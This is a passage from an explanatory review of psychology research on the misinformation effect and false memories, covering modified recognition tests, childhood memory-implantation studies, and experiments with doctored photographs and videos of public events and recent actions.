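The MIT experiment had no test of this kind, so any of these processes could have produced its participants' false answers.

### What the modified test found

In their own experiments, McCloskey and Zaragoza showed slides of a maintenance man who enters an office and repairs a chair. Each group saw him use a hammer, a wrench or a screwdriver, and then read an account that either named the wrong tool or just called it a tool. In six experiments with the modified test, they found no significant difference between misled and control items, and concluded that they had no evidence that misinformation impairs memory.

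That conclusion was stronger than their data allowed. Payne, Toglia and Anastasi (1994) list the results of all six in *Recognition performance level and the magnitude of the misinformation effect*. Misled people did worse in four and better in two, with averages of 71.5% for misled items and 74.5% for control items. A small effect could easily have gone unnoticed, particularly because guessing hides half of it. If misinformation in the invented example had wiped out 10 of the 50 memories of the hammer, 40 people would remember it and 30 of the other 60 would guess correctly. The score would be 70% instead of 75%, a drop of only five points for ten lost memories.

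To get around this problem, Payne and colleagues combined 44 results from published experiments that used the modified test. Only 14 were statistically significant on their own, but overall accuracy averaged 71.7% for misled items and 75.8% for control items, a difference well beyond chance. After correction for guessing, these averages imply that people still remembered about 52% of control details and 43% of misled ones. By that estimate, misinformation made roughly one in six of the original memories unavailable.

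The estimate is shaky. The effect averaged 7.4 points when the test came at least a day after the event and 2.6 points when everything took place in one session. But much of the long-delay effect comes from five results in two papers by overlapping teams that included Ceci and Toglia. Without those five, the long-delay average drops to about 2.8 points and the overall average to about 2.6. The true average would be even lower if researchers were reluctant to publish experiments in which misled people did better, which Payne and colleagues acknowledge is possible because no theory predicts that result.

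They also found larger effects in experiments where the control group remembered more, which makes sense if misinformation can damage only what people remember. Chance can produce the same pattern, since an unusually high control score widens the gap between the groups. But chance should also have produced a similar number of large effects in the opposite direction, and there were very few. The effects of memory and delay are hard to separate in these studies, because researchers who plan a long delay tend to make the event easier to remember. In one set of experiments by Belli and others, people tested later had seen each slide for 5 seconds, while those tested immediately had seen it for 0.3 seconds.

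### Asking for both details

Some psychologists thought that the modified test failed to detect some of the memory impairment caused by misinformation. On an ordinary test, or in a police interview, a witness who thinks of the screwdriver will probably say so and stop there. On the modified test the screwdriver is not an option, so the witness must keep searching memory and may eventually recall the hammer. Belli, Lindsay and colleagues (1994), in *Memory impairment and source misattribution in postevent misinformation experiments*, cite a 1989 finding by Loftus and others that fits this account. People who had read a false detail took longer to pick the original on the modified test.

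Belli and colleagues used a test that let people report both the true detail and the false one. They showed 72 students the maintenance-man slides and then a narrative that was wrong about two of four objects. Before the test, they warned the students that the narrative contradicted the slides on some points and asked them to write down every detail they remembered from either source. Students who remembered both tools could write "hammer" and "screwdriver", so they had nothing to gain by deferring to the narrative.

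The students recalled the original detail for 36.8% of the misled items and 47.2% of the control items. The difference barely reached significance on a one-sided test, and guessing could explain part of it. Belli and colleagues gave the same test to 36 people who had never seen the critical objects, and these people's guesses would have been right 7.8% of the time on control items and 2.8% on misled ones. Most of the difference in guessing came from "Coke" and "hammer". When the researchers dropped those two items and two that hardly anyone recalled, guessing no longer favoured the control items, but the gap in recall was still 12.5 percentage points. Recall of misled items was also poorer in three further experiments, and the researchers concluded that misinformation can impair memory even when the test comes minutes after the event.

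Their results also show that the false detail usually does not erase the true one. Students in the misled condition wrote down the original detail 53 times, and in 36 of those cases they also wrote the false one, so both details were in memory together. Replacement may still explain the cases where the original was missing, but it cannot be a general account of what happens when someone reads a false detail.

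### Remembering the detail but not where it came from

The source-monitoring account explains how a witness can keep both memories and still give the wrong answer. Lindsay and Johnson, its main proponents in this dispute, hold that people judge where a detail came from by its qualities, such as how vivid it is and what else they remember with it, because memories carry no record of their origin. A person who misjudges the source of the screwdriver, like the one who pictured the chloroform rag, sincerely remembers seeing it, whereas the people in McCloskey and Zaragoza's explanation accept the screwdriver only because they have no better information.

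In 1989 Lindsay and Johnson reported that the misinformation effect depends on the question people are asked. When asked whether an item had been in the picture, yes or no, people who had read a misleading text made more errors. The effect disappeared when people could instead choose among possible sources for each item. A plausible reason is that a yes-or-no question encourages people to go by whether an item seems familiar, as items from the text do, while a question about sources makes them think about why it seems familiar.

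*Source Memory and Eyewitness Suggestibility in Older Adults* describes the same pattern in 128 older people. They looked at a picture and described it in writing, then read a text about it that was either accurate or partly false, and described the scene again. On a surprise yes-or-no test, those who had read the partly false text more often said the false details had been in the picture. Among those who took a source test instead, the false text made no difference.

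These results are good evidence that some errors on yes-or-no tests come from hasty judgment and not from lasting confusion. They reveal less about the original memory, because someone can know that the screwdriver came from the text and still be unable to recall the hammer. Source tests and the modified test do not contradict each other, because source tests measure whether people believe they saw the false detail, while the modified test measures whether they can still recognise the true one.

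Asking about sources does not always remove the errors either, as the source test by Sharma and colleagues showed. In the experiment by Belli and colleagues, the students reported the false detail 117 times, and in 11 of those cases they wrote it down twice, meaning they thought they had both seen and read it. They did this after an explicit warning and within minutes of reading the narrative. Confusion is probably more common outside the laboratory, where the delays are longer. Loftus and colleagues write in their 2025 review that people make source-monitoring errors as they try to fill gaps in a fading memory. They add that repeated misinformation is more persuasive when people meet it in several forms rather than one, perhaps because they cannot trace it to a single source.

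### Where the dispute stands

The basic finding has been replicated. In *The misinformation effect* (2026), Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues, including Loftus, repeated the 648-student experiment online with an accident filmed in the video game *Grand Theft Auto*. In a second session, participants read statements attributed to other witnesses, which named the right traffic sign, the wrong one or none. Misled participants again chose the correct sign less often than the control group. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists only this replication in its entry *Semantic integration of verbal information into a visual memory*, although hundreds of experiments have used a similar procedure. A 2026 experiment on AI summaries also reused the stop and yield signs.

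Wiechert and colleagues then tested whether people merely go along with the experimenter. They repeated the procedure with four possible answers and let participants bet points on them according to their confidence, which gave participants a reason to report what they really remembered. The effect shrank but did not disappear. The 1978 debriefing had suggested that compliance was rare, but this more careful test indicates that compliance, or some other form of strategic answering, accounts for part of the effect.

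Wiechert and colleagues also reversed the order, so that people met the misleading version before the event. If later details overwrite or block earlier ones, misinformation that comes first should cause no errors. If people report whichever detail is more active in memory, it could still cause some. They found no misinformation effect and take this as support for overwriting or blocking, but they warn that the result may instead reflect the event being the more recent memory. However, Lindsay and Johnson had reported in 1989 that a misleading text causes errors even when people read it before they see the picture, which confusion about sources can explain but overwriting cannot. The experiments used different materials and tests, and nobody has yet reconciled the two results.

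Most researchers now accept that several processes contribute to the misinformation effect. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us* attributes it to a mixture of memory and strategy, partly because warnings that come after the misinformation reduce it. The meta-analysis also suggests treating the effect as a group of related phenomena because the results vary widely. There is strong evidence for misattribution and for people filling gaps with whatever they have read. There is reasonably good evidence that misinformation also makes the original harder to remember, but in experiments designed to isolate that harm, it is usually much smaller than the drop in accuracy on an ordinary test.

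Whether the original detail is altered or only blocked remains unsettled, and experiments may never settle it. Loftus and colleagues explained in 1978 that those who believe the memory has changed cannot prove that the old version will never come back, because their opponents can always reply that nobody has yet found the right cue. A particular question or warning can recover some of the missing details, which proves that those details were still there, but a failure to recover the rest does not prove that they are gone.

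## Faked childhood photographs and invented childhood events

The people in the traffic experiments had all seen an accident, and the misinformation concerned only a detail. In the 1990s psychologists began to ask whether suggestion could also produce a memory of a whole event that never happened. They were worried about therapists who encouraged adults to search for forgotten memories of childhood abuse, sometimes with guided imagery, in which a person closes their eyes and pictures a scene. Planting a memory of abuse would have been unethical, so researchers chose milder events.

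### Lost in the mall

Loftus and Pickrell (1995), in *The Formation of False Memories*, set the pattern for later implantation studies. They recruited 24 people aged 18 to 53, each with a relative who knew about their childhood. The relative supplied three true events and confirmed that the participant had not been lost in a shopping mall at about age five. The researchers then wrote a false story using details from the relative about where the family used to shop and who usually went along. In every version, the child got lost for a long time in a mall or large store, cried, and met an elderly woman who helped.

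Participants received a booklet with all four stories and believed that their relative had supplied every one. They wrote down what they remembered of each event, or that they did not remember it. Over the following weeks, an interviewer questioned them twice and was friendly but pressed for details.

In the booklet, seven of the 24 people reported some memory of getting lost. One later changed her mind, which left six, or 25%. With so few people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 45%. Loftus and Pickrell did not claim to show how many people could be misled, and called their result an "existence proof". They also counted partial memories, which could include speculation about how the event might have happened. In the second interview, five of the people who reported a false memory rated its clarity at an average of 3.6 out of 10, compared with 6.3 for their true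 memories.

Murphy, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Mall Again*, repeated the study with 123 people in Ireland. They preregistered it, publishing their methods and planned analyses in advance. They excluded another 63 people whose relatives said they might really have got lost in a shopping centre.

In the booklet, 15% of participants reported a false memory. The figure rose to 19% in the first interview and 35% in the second. Murphy and colleagues suggest that the rate may have climbed, as it had not in 1995, because they trained their interviewers to encourage people to imagine and speculate. By the second interview, ten people (8%) had full false memories and 33 (27%) had partial ones. A memory counted as partial only if the participant reported at least some element of memory, not just speculation.

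### The balloon ride

In 2002 Kimberley Wade, Maryanne Garry, Don Read and Stephen Lindsay used a photograph instead of the written story. Family members of 20 students secretly supplied pictures of the students aged four to eight. The researchers used Photoshop to cut out the child and at least one relative and paste them into the basket of a hot-air balloon. The families said none of the students had ever been in a balloon.

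The students thought the study was about how people reminisce. In three interviews over one to two weeks, they looked at the fake picture and three genuine ones and tried to recall each event. If they could not remember the balloon ride, the interviewer told them this was common with childhood events, then asked them to close their eyes and imagine the ride, including who was with them, the weather and the view from the basket. The students also took copies of the pictures home and spent a few minutes each night trying to remember the events.

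Five judges read the transcripts of the first and last interviews and sorted the students into four categories. They agreed on 85% of the classifications and put the disputed cases in the most conservative category.

| Category | What the student reported | First interview | Last interview | Average confidence that the ride happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear false memory | Memories of the ride itself, with details not in the picture | 1 | 4 | 67% |
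| Partial false memory | Details such as feelings or who was there, but no memory of the ride itself | 6 | 6 | 25% |
| Trying to recall | Images of the ride, which the student did not claim as memories | 3 | 5 | 20% |
| No memory | No attempt at recall | 10 | 5 | 0% |

Four of the students, or 20%, formed a clear false memory of the ride. This is better evidence of false memory than the usual figure of half, which also counts six students with partial memories. Those six were only 25% confident that the ride had taken place, hardly more than the students who were still trying to recall it, and people who think an event probably didn't happen do not remember it in any ordinary sense.

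Some of those four changed their accounts a great deal. In the first interview, one student reported having "no memory whatsoever". By the last, the student was fairly certain of having gone up about 20 metres, for around $10, while their mother took the photograph from the ground.

Across all the reports of the balloon ride, fewer than 30% of the statements described something visible in the faked photograph. The rest came from the imagery exercises, real events and the students' own reasoning. The photograph seems to have served mainly as proof that the ride had happened. Several students reasoned aloud that it must have happened because there was a picture of it.

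The experiment had no group interviewed without the fake photograph, so it can't show how much the photograph added to the effects of guided imagery and repeated questioning. In *Doctored Photographs Create False Memories of Spectacular Childhood Events*, Johnson, Magnussen and colleagues repeated the study in Scandinavia and found the same basic result, with nearly half of their participants claiming to remember the fake event.

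### Photographs compared with stories

In 2005, Garry and Wade gave 44 people either a doctored photograph or a short written description of an invented childhood balloon ride. Over a week, they asked each person to remember the ride and three real events. The description produced more false memory reports than the photograph did.

Their explanation is that a story leaves more to the imagination than a photograph, which shows what the scene looked like. A reader has to supply the faces, the weather and the view, probably by drawing on real memories. Details that people invent themselves come to mind easily and feel familiar, and they may mistake that familiarity for a memory. A photograph may also give them more reasons for doubt. Wade and her co-authors had pointed out in 2002 that a participant might recognise the image of their father as coming from another family picture.

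If this is right, a photograph that shows the people but not the event should make a false story easier to believe. Lindsay, Hagen and colleagues had already found such a result in *True Photographs and False Memories* (2004). They told 45 undergraduates about two real events from their school days and a false one, in which the student and a friend had put Slime, a brightly coloured toy gel, in their teacher's desk in first or second grade. The researchers used the real teacher's name, and the students' parents confirmed that the prank had never happened. Half the students also received their real class photograph from that year. All of them did guided imagery and tried for a week to remember the prank.

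The judges, who did not know which students had received a photograph, concluded that by the second session 65.2% of the students with the photograph remembered the prank, compared with 22.7% of those without it. The difference is statistically significant but imprecise, because the groups had only 23 and 22 students. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 14 to 63 percentage points.

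The photograph contained no false information. Lindsay and colleagues suggest that it made the story more credible, helped students speculate, such as about which classmate had been their accomplice, and supplied real faces that they could blend with an imagined scene. Both groups reported working on the task about six times during the week, so the students given the photograph had not simply spent more time on it. Many were surprised to learn the truth. One said that, without the explanation, they would have gone home believing they had played the prank.

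These two experiments complicate the idea that pictures are more persuasive than words. In 1978, Loftus and her co-authors suspected that a false detail would mislead people more if it looked like the picture in the test. But a convincing fake picture may be less effective than a few sentences at creating a false memory of a whole childhood event. Psychologists have since made similar comparisons between deepfakes and text, but for events in the news or popular culture rather than a person's own past.

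### Eight studies with one definition

Rates of false memory in published implantation studies of healthy young adults range from 0% to 65%, partly because researchers defined a false memory differently. Some required only that a person claim to remember the event, while others required details beyond the original suggestion or a minimum score on a rating scale.

Scoboria, Wade and colleagues (2016), in *A Mega-analysis of Memory Reports from Eight Peer-reviewed False Memory Implantation Studies*, collected the 423 original transcripts and recoded them under one set of rules. To count as a false memory, a report had to show at least moderate acceptance that the event had happened, some mental imagery and some detail that went beyond the suggestion. A report did not count if the person finally denied having a memory, however vivid the description.

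By these rules, 30.4% of participants had a false memory. Another 23% accepted to some degree that the event had happened but did not meet the criteria for remembering it, and a further 10.4% described it vividly but said they did not remember it. The remaining 36% showed no sign of believing or remembering it.

The rate also varied with the technique.

| Technique | False memories with it | False memories without it |
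|---|---|---|
| Personal details in the suggestion, such as a teacher's name | 39.6% | 24.0% |
| Instructions to imagine the event | 37.3% | 19.0% |
| A photograph that appeared to show the event | 25.9% | 33.6% |

The last row only weakly supports Garry and Wade's finding. Their 44 participants are among the 423, and the plausible range for the difference runs from about zero to 16 points. All the doctored photographs showed a balloon ride, which people may find harder to "remember" than trouble with a teacher. Scoboria and colleagues warn that nobody randomly assigned participants across the eight studies, so other differences between the studies could explain the results in any of these rows.

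The rate was 46.1% when researchers combined personal details with guided imagery and used no photograph of the event. The overall figure of 30.4% averages strong and weak methods, including some conditions designed to produce few false memories, so it doesn't measure how suggestible people are in general.

### What should count

The psychologists Chris Brewin and Bernice Andrews think that even these figures are too high. In their Scientific American article *People Likely Aren’t as Susceptible to False Memories as Researchers Thought*, they ask whether participants would agree that they had a memory, not just a belief based on a relative's word, and whether some of what they recalled might be true. In a 2017 review, they averaged results across studies and concluded that no more than about 15% of participants form false memories. Scoboria and colleagues replied that such an average hides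 the influence of technique, and that Brewin and Andrews were wrong to imply that it sets a limit for real cases.

The Irish replication gave both sides better evidence, because Murphy and colleagues published their data and asked participants directly whether they remembered getting lost. Only 14% said they did. Another 52% said they did not remember it but believed it had happened.

In *Lost in the Mall?* (2024), Andrews and Brewin re-examined the transcripts of the 43 people whom Murphy and colleagues had classed as having false memories. On average, these people explicitly recalled fewer than two of six core details of the suggested story. About 21 of the 43 (20% of those with full memories and 58% of those with partial memories) did not recall being lost.

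Andrews and Brewin also found that about half of the 43 had described something that might really have happened to them, such as getting lost in a different shop. After the researchers excluded these people, required a minimum of core details and took account of what participants said about their own memories, the rate fell to 4%, or about five of the 123.

Wade and others answered in *Still Lost in the Mall* that memory is reconstructive, so researchers should expect a false memory to contain pieces of real experience, general knowledge and speculation. They added that even a low rate of false memories can matter in practice. Szojka, Block and La Rooy (2025), in *Is It Time to Leave the Shopping Mall Behind?*, side largely with Andrews and Brewin but criticise the coding in both analyses. Researchers usually measure agreement between coders with kappa, which is 0 when they agree no more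 often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.60 for Murphy and colleagues and as low as 0.49 for Andrews and Brewin, both below the common standard of 0.8.

The same 123 people therefore yield very different rates.

| Way of counting | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues, full and partial memories | 35% |
| Murphy and colleagues, full memories only | 8% |
| Participants who said they remembered the event | 14% |
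| Participants who said they remembered it or believed it had happened | 66% |
| Andrews and Brewin, after all exclusions | 4% |

The critics are right that 35% is too high for memories of being lost, if about half of those people never recalled being lost. But 4% is probably too low, because someone who moves a real fright from one shop to another and adds an elderly woman who was never there has made a source-monitoring error caused by the suggestion. The participants' own figure of 14% is a reasonable middle estimate. It may be slightly low, because participants were also stricter than the coders about true events. They said they remembered 75% of them, while the coders counted 87% as remembered. Lindsay and colleagues had conceded part of the critics' case in 2004, when they argued that images without memories should not count as false memories. Students who reported only images gave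 ratings much closer to those of students who reported nothing.

Scoboria and colleagues cite evidence that believing an event happened can be enough to change what people do, whether or not they remember it. Murphy and colleagues also showed extracts from the interviews to 1,006 members of the public, who judged that the speaker was remembering the false event in 39% of cases. These readers had no warning that any of the memories might be false. Szojka and colleagues point out that jurors in a real trial would also hear cross-examination.

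### Why these rates differ from those for single details

Loftus (1997), in *Creating False Memories*, wrote that changing a detail or two in an intact memory is one thing and planting a memory of a whole event is "quite another". In the MIT experiment, people looked at an edited photograph minutes after the original and then chose an answer on a screen. In an implantation study, participants spend a week or more trying to recall a supposed event from early childhood, with an interviewer's encouragement and apparent proof from their family. They then have to describe the event in their own words.

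The percentages also measure different things. The Irish study's 35% is a share of people, each of whom heard one false story, while the MIT study's 31.4% for people who saw edited photographs is a share of answers, averaged over 12 questions per person. Counting everyone who gave at least one false answer would probably have made the MIT figures far higher, even in the control group, where people averaged 2.3 false answers each.

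Implantation studies usually have no control group of that kind, because few people would spontaneously report a balloon ride they never took. Researchers can therefore attribute nearly the whole rate of false memories to the procedure, except for any reports of real events that the relatives have forgotten. In the MIT study, the effect is only the difference from the control group.

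## Doctored pictures and videos of public events and recent actions

Some experiments resemble the MIT study more closely than the implantation studies do. In these, people answered questions about news events or about things they had done a few days or hours before, and the misinformation was usually a single doctored picture or a short video. They all predate generative AI, and the researchers or a graphic artist made the fakes by hand.

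### Two protests

In *Changing History*, Sacchi, Agnoli and Loftus (2007) showed Italian adults genuine or doctored photographs of two protests. One was the well-known picture of a man standing in front of a row of tanks during the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests in Beijing. The other showed a peaceful anti-war demonstration in Rome in 2003. According to Live Science's *Fake Photos Alter Real Memories*, the researchers added a crowd watching from the sidelines to the Beijing picture, and riot police and a menacing masked protester to the Rome picture.

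People who saw the doctored Beijing picture gave higher estimates of how many people had taken part in the protest. Those who saw the doctored Rome picture rated the demonstration as more violent and more negative, and recalled more physical confrontation, property damage and injuries. They were also less inclined to join future protests.

UC Irvine's *Researchers find memory can be manipulated by photos* (2007) said that people remembered the events as bigger and more violent "than they really were". The paper's own summary reports only a difference between people who saw a doctored photograph and people who saw the genuine one. The genuine photograph may also have influenced people's answers, since a picture of a single man on an empty road could make a protest seem smaller than it was. As in the MIT experiment, the comparison group saw the genuine image again, so the difference between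 the groups may overstate the harm done by the doctored one.

Many of the participants can't have had much memory of Beijing to distort. The 187 students in the first experiment had an average age of 22, according to the teaching summary *Sacchi et al. (2007) Changing history*. The Rome protest had taken place about a year earlier, according to New University's *Elizabeth Loftus and Memory* (2007), so the average student would have been about seven during the 1989 Beijing protest. Participants in the study ranged in age from 19 to 84, so all were old enough to remember Rome, and the doctored photographs affected both the students and the older adults.

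But even people who followed the news from Rome would rarely have known how many demonstrators were hurt. Someone estimating that number just after seeing a photograph of riot police may sensibly use the photograph as evidence. The experiment therefore shows that doctored pictures change what people believe about a public event, but it is weaker evidence that they change what people remember.

### Political events that never happened

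Frenda, Knowles and colleagues (2013), in *False memories of fabricated political events*, asked people directly whether they remembered events. In May 2010 the online magazine *Slate* invited its readers to take a survey about notable political moments of the previous decade, and 5,269 completed it. Each reader saw four events, each with a photograph and caption. Three of the events were real, and the other, always shown third, was one of five fabricated events. For each event, readers could answer that they remembered seeing it, remembered it happening but not seeing it, did not remember it, or remembered it differently.

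| Invented event | Photograph | Readers who said they remembered it |
|---|---|---|
| Hillary Clinton airs an advertisement linking Barack Obama to a controversial pastor | Altered | 68% |
| Dick Cheney rebukes John Edwards in a debate for mentioning his daughter's sexual orientation | Genuine | 65% |
| Obama shakes hands with the president of Iran | Altered | 47% |
| Senator Joseph Lieberman votes "guilty" at Bill Clinton's impeachment trial | Altered | 40% |
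| George W. Bush entertains a baseball star at his ranch during Hurricane Katrina | Altered | 31% |

Overall, 50% of readers said they remembered the invented event, and 27% said they remembered seeing it. The 27% figure is closer to a strict rate of false memory, since the 50% may include many readers who believed the event happened but didn't remember it. Some readers added convincing detail. One, who had supported Edwards, recalled cringing a little when he brought up Cheney's daughter.

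At the end, the researchers told readers that one of the four events was false and asked them to pick it out. Overall, 63% chose correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Among readers who had claimed to remember the false event, 53% identified it, and the figures imply about 73% for everyone else. So roughly a quarter of the whole sample claimed to remember the false event and still failed to identify it after the warning.

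It is hard to tell from these rates how much the photographs contributed, because no one read a caption without seeing its photograph. The Cheney event had the second-highest rate although its photograph was genuine, perhaps because Cheney and Edwards had discussed the daughter, amicably, during that debate. Genuine photographs can also mislead. Frenda and colleagues describe an experiment by Garry and others in which a photograph of a hurricane's aftermath made people more likely to misremember deaths and injuries in a news report they had read.

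It is also unclear how many readers would have claimed to remember any plausible political story. Those who remembered more of the true events were also more likely to remember the false one. Frenda and colleagues suggest that political awareness may make people more susceptible to false memories. A simpler possibility is that some people say "I remember" more readily than others, which would raise their scores for both true and false events.

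Political preference made a difference for two of the five events. The odds of remembering Bush's holiday were 3.2 times as high for liberals as for conservatives, and the odds of remembering seeing Obama's handshake were 1.9 times as high for conservatives as for liberals. The researchers propose that people readily accept a false event when someone they dislike does something they disapprove of, or when someone they like does something they approve of. In a follow-up survey, 205 other people rated four of the events. Liberals and conservatives differed in how well their opinion of the politician's side matched their opinion of the act for only two events, Bush's holiday and Obama's handshake. People also found events easier to imagine when those two opinions matched.

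The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Only 285 of the *Slate* readers called themselves conservative, or about 57 for each invented event, and the true odds ratio for Bush's holiday could be anywhere from 1.4 to 7.3. The two results also use different measures, since one counts everyone who remembered the event and the other counts only those who remembered seeing it. The follow-up did not test memory.

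### Videos of actions people never performed

False memories of recent actions are more surprising than false memories of political events. People can check a photograph against their own memory of what they did two days ago, but most have no personal memory of a political event.

Nash, Wade and Lindsay (2009), in *Digitally manipulating memory*, had people watch and copy simple actions. The participants later saw doctored videos suggesting that they had performed some extra actions. They also imagined performing some of those extra actions and some other actions. Two weeks later, they took a memory test. The video or the imagining alone was often enough to make people believe they had performed, or remember performing, an action they never had. The combined effect was at least as large as the sum of the separate effects.

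In *Why do Doctored Images Distort Memory?* (2009), Nash, Wade and Brewer used a version of the same procedure with 60 students and staff at the University of Warwick. Each participant sat across a table from a research assistant, watched her perform a 15-second action, such as looking under the table, and then copied it. Each pair did this for 26 actions while a camera recorded them both.

After the participant left, the assistant filmed herself performing two more actions, such as saluting and clapping. The researchers then combined this footage, in a split screen, with unused footage of the participant watching her. The resulting clips never showed the participant performing the added actions, but they implied it, because the participant had copied every action she demonstrated earlier.

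Two days later the participants watched 12 clips, including the two fakes, without being told where the footage came from. They saw the sequence twice, solved anagrams for five minutes, and then rated from 1 to 8 how strongly they believed they had performed each action and, separately, how clearly they remembered doing so. The two ratings distinguish belief from recollection, which the MIT experiment did not do. Two other actions, which the participants had neither performed nor seen on video, served as a neutral control.

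One group of 20 saw the split-screen clips. Another 20 saw the same clips with their own half of the screen masked, and the last 20 saw a stranger performing the actions in a different room. All three groups gave higher belief and memory ratings to the actions in the video than to the control actions. The split-screen clips had the largest effect, with a d above 1.2 against either of the other versions. The masked clips, which showed only the assistant, were no more effective than the clips of a stranger.

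Nash, Wade and Brewer conclude that two processes were at work. Any footage of a salute makes the idea of saluting come to mind more easily, and people can mistake this familiarity for a memory of having done it. Footage that includes the participant also looks like proof, so people more readily accept a vague mental image as a memory.

These false memories were not always firm. When the experimenters revealed that two of the actions in the video had never been performed, 60% of participants identified both, although many said they were only making educated guesses. *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events* nevertheless reports a replication of the effect, using the same split-screen procedure with 20 people, who rated the fake actions only somewhat lower than the real ones and far higher than new ones. According to the British Psychological Society's account of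 that experiment, 68% of the memory ratings for fake actions indicated remembering. That is much higher than the rate for any edited photograph in the MIT study, but the participants had already performed 26 similar actions and could easily confuse a fake one, such as a salute, with the rest.

All of this work appeared long before the MIT preprint, in which Pataranutaporn and colleagues called their study the first on manipulated video and false memory.

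### False confessions and false witness statements

The same laboratory also tested whether doctored video could make people act on a false claim. For *Innocent But Proven Guilty* (2008), Nash and Wade filmed 30 students as they bet fake money on quiz questions. The students were supposed to take money from the "bank" when a green tick appeared on the screen and pay money back when a red cross appeared. Using Final Cut Pro on an iMac, the researchers replaced a tick with a cross, so that an honest student appeared to be taking money after a wrong answer. A few hours later, they accused each student of taking money they should have paid back. They showed half the students the video and told the other half only that it existed.

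All 30 students signed a confession. The 15 who saw the video all signed at the first request, compared with 11 of the 15 who were only told about it. Judges read transcripts of what the students said to a supposed fellow participant. They concluded that everyone who had seen the video at least partly believed the accusation, compared with 10 of the 15 who had not. The video had less influence on full belief, which the judges attributed to ten people in one group and nine in the other. Only one student, who had seen the video, described in detail how the mistake had happened. Much of the effect seems to have come from the accusation itself, probably because most students had answered many questions wrongly and could imagine having slipped up once.

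In *Can fabricated evidence induce false eyewitness testimony?* (Wade, Green and Nash, 2010), 60 people did the gambling task beside a member of the research team who posed as another participant. The researchers later claimed that this person, rather than the real participant, had cheated, and asked for a signed statement from anyone who had seen it happen. They warned that they could use the statement in disciplinary action. A third of the participants saw a doctored video of the cheating, a third heard that such a video existed, and a third heard only the accusation.

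According to the University of Warwick's press release *Fake video dramatically alters eyewitness accounts*, nearly 40% of people who saw the video signed at the first request and another 10% at the second, compared with 10% of people who heard about the video and about 5% of the control group. Wade and colleagues report that people who saw the video were three times as likely to sign as people in the other groups, which doesn't match the release's figures.

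This is probably because the two lower figures count only the first request. Wright, Nash and Wade (2015), in *Encouraging eyewitnesses to falsely corroborate allegations*, give an overall signing rate of 28% for the earlier experiment, or about 17 of the 60 people. If ten of those 17 had seen the video, about seven of the other 40 people eventually signed, which is roughly 17%, or a third of the rate in the video group.

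According to the university's release, almost half of the people who saw the video were prepared to believe it over what they had seen for themselves. But signing does not show that they remembered any cheating. They had been busy with their own bets when it supposedly took place, so they may have seen nothing relevant either way and signed because the video seemed conclusive or because the experimenter wanted them to.

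The follow-up by Wright and colleagues supports this reading. They used the same task with 72 people, half of whom met a friendly experimenter and half a cold one. Everyone heard that video evidence existed, and half also saw it. After two requests, 38 people had signed. Seeing the video roughly tripled the odds of signing, and so did the experimenter's friendliness. In secretly recorded conversations afterwards, only seven of the 38 invented details of the cheating, such as having glimpsed the other person scooping up money, and some of those seven had not seen the video. Doctored video can produce false testimony, but most of the people who gave it showed no sign of a false memory.

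### Does a fake have to look real?

Sacchi and colleagues had suggested that much of a doctored photograph's influence comes from its apparent authenticity. If so, more convincing fakes should have a stronger effect. Nash (2018) tested this in *Changing Beliefs about Past Public Events with Believable and Unbelievable Doctored Photographs* by adding groups who saw an obvious fake.

The first of his three experiments was about the torch relay before the 2012 London Olympics. A graphic artist took a photograph of a runner passing a cheering crowd, added protest placards and riot police, and made the runner look worried. Some participants saw the original, some saw the doctored version, and others saw the doctored version with a prominent note on it saying it had been Photoshopped. The other two experiments used a photograph of the 2011 wedding of Prince William and Kate Middleton, to which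 the artist added protesters and police. In these experiments, the obvious fake was simply badly edited, with some figures the wrong size or colour and a police motorcycle missing its front wheel.

After looking at one of the photographs, participants answered questions about the event from memory. The main question was how many of every thousand spectators had come to protest. The median answers were as follows.

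| Event | Genuine photograph | Convincing fake | Obvious fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torch relay, 203 people | 5 | 35 | 10 |
| Royal wedding, 174 people | 3 | 11 | 10 |
| Royal wedding, 212 people | 10 | 20 | 10 |

Both kinds of fake raised the estimates significantly in all three experiments, even in the last row, where the obvious fake left the median unchanged but shifted the answers as a whole upwards. Nash combined the experiments and found an effect equivalent to a d of 0.70 for convincing fakes and 0.50 for obvious ones. The 0.70 is close to the average of 0.735 for the misinformation effect in general, although that average concerns accuracy about details and Nash measured rough estimates.

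Realism probably adds something to a fake's effect, although Nash concludes that making the fakes obvious did not reliably reduce it. The obvious fake had the smaller effect in every experiment, and the best estimate is that it keeps about 70% of the effect of a convincing one. The difference between them, 0.20, is on the edge of statistical significance, with a plausible range from zero to 0.40.

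The participants did not simply guess what Nash wanted. In the third experiment he added questions about policing to mislead suspicious participants, and only five of 217 came close to guessing the purpose. Some may have missed the signs of forgery, however. When Nash showed the torch picture to 32 other people, five could not say afterwards what was written in the note on it. The people who rated the bad wedding picture as unconvincing already knew it was doctored, but the participants in the experiments had no such hint.

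Nash offers two explanations for why an obviously fake photograph can still influence people, and neither requires them to trust it. One is familiarity, as with the footage of saluting. The other is that a picture of protesters may remind people of real protests they have seen on television, which they then confuse with the relay or the wedding.

These experiments measured a belief, though, and a loosely held one. Few people know how many protesters attended a royal wedding, so even a poor hint can change their guesses. The fakes had weaker effects on estimates of arrests and violence, and no reliable effect on answers to most other questions, such as how much the public had supported the wedding. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a 2025 review of research on deepfakes (realistic AI-made videos, images or recordings of people doing or saying things they did not), describes the effect of doctored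 photographs in these experiments as small but consistent. That description fits the full set of questions but understates the effect on estimates of the number of protesters.

The split-screen experiment does not contradict Nash's result, even though its most credible video had by far the largest effect. The three versions of that video did not differ in technical quality, and the masked clips used the same footage of the assistant. The masked clips were less effective because they no longer implied anything about what the participant had done. The effect depended on whether the video seemed to prove the false claim, which an ordinary split screen could achieve.

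Together, these experiments suggest that a more realistic fake is only modestly more effective when people remember little of the event and are open to suggestion. Realism could matter more when a fake contradicts something people remember well, because they then have a reason to look for flaws. None of the experiments tested this by varying the realism of a fake about participants' own recent actions.

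Before generative AI, psychologists had controlled evidence that doctored photographs change beliefs about public events and that doctored videos can create false memories of recent actions. They had also obtained false reports from thousands of people online, but without a control group they could not tell how much the pictures contributed. The MIT experiment compared a doctored photograph with a doctored video of the same scene, which none of the earlier experiments had done.

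## Deepfake videos compared with plain text

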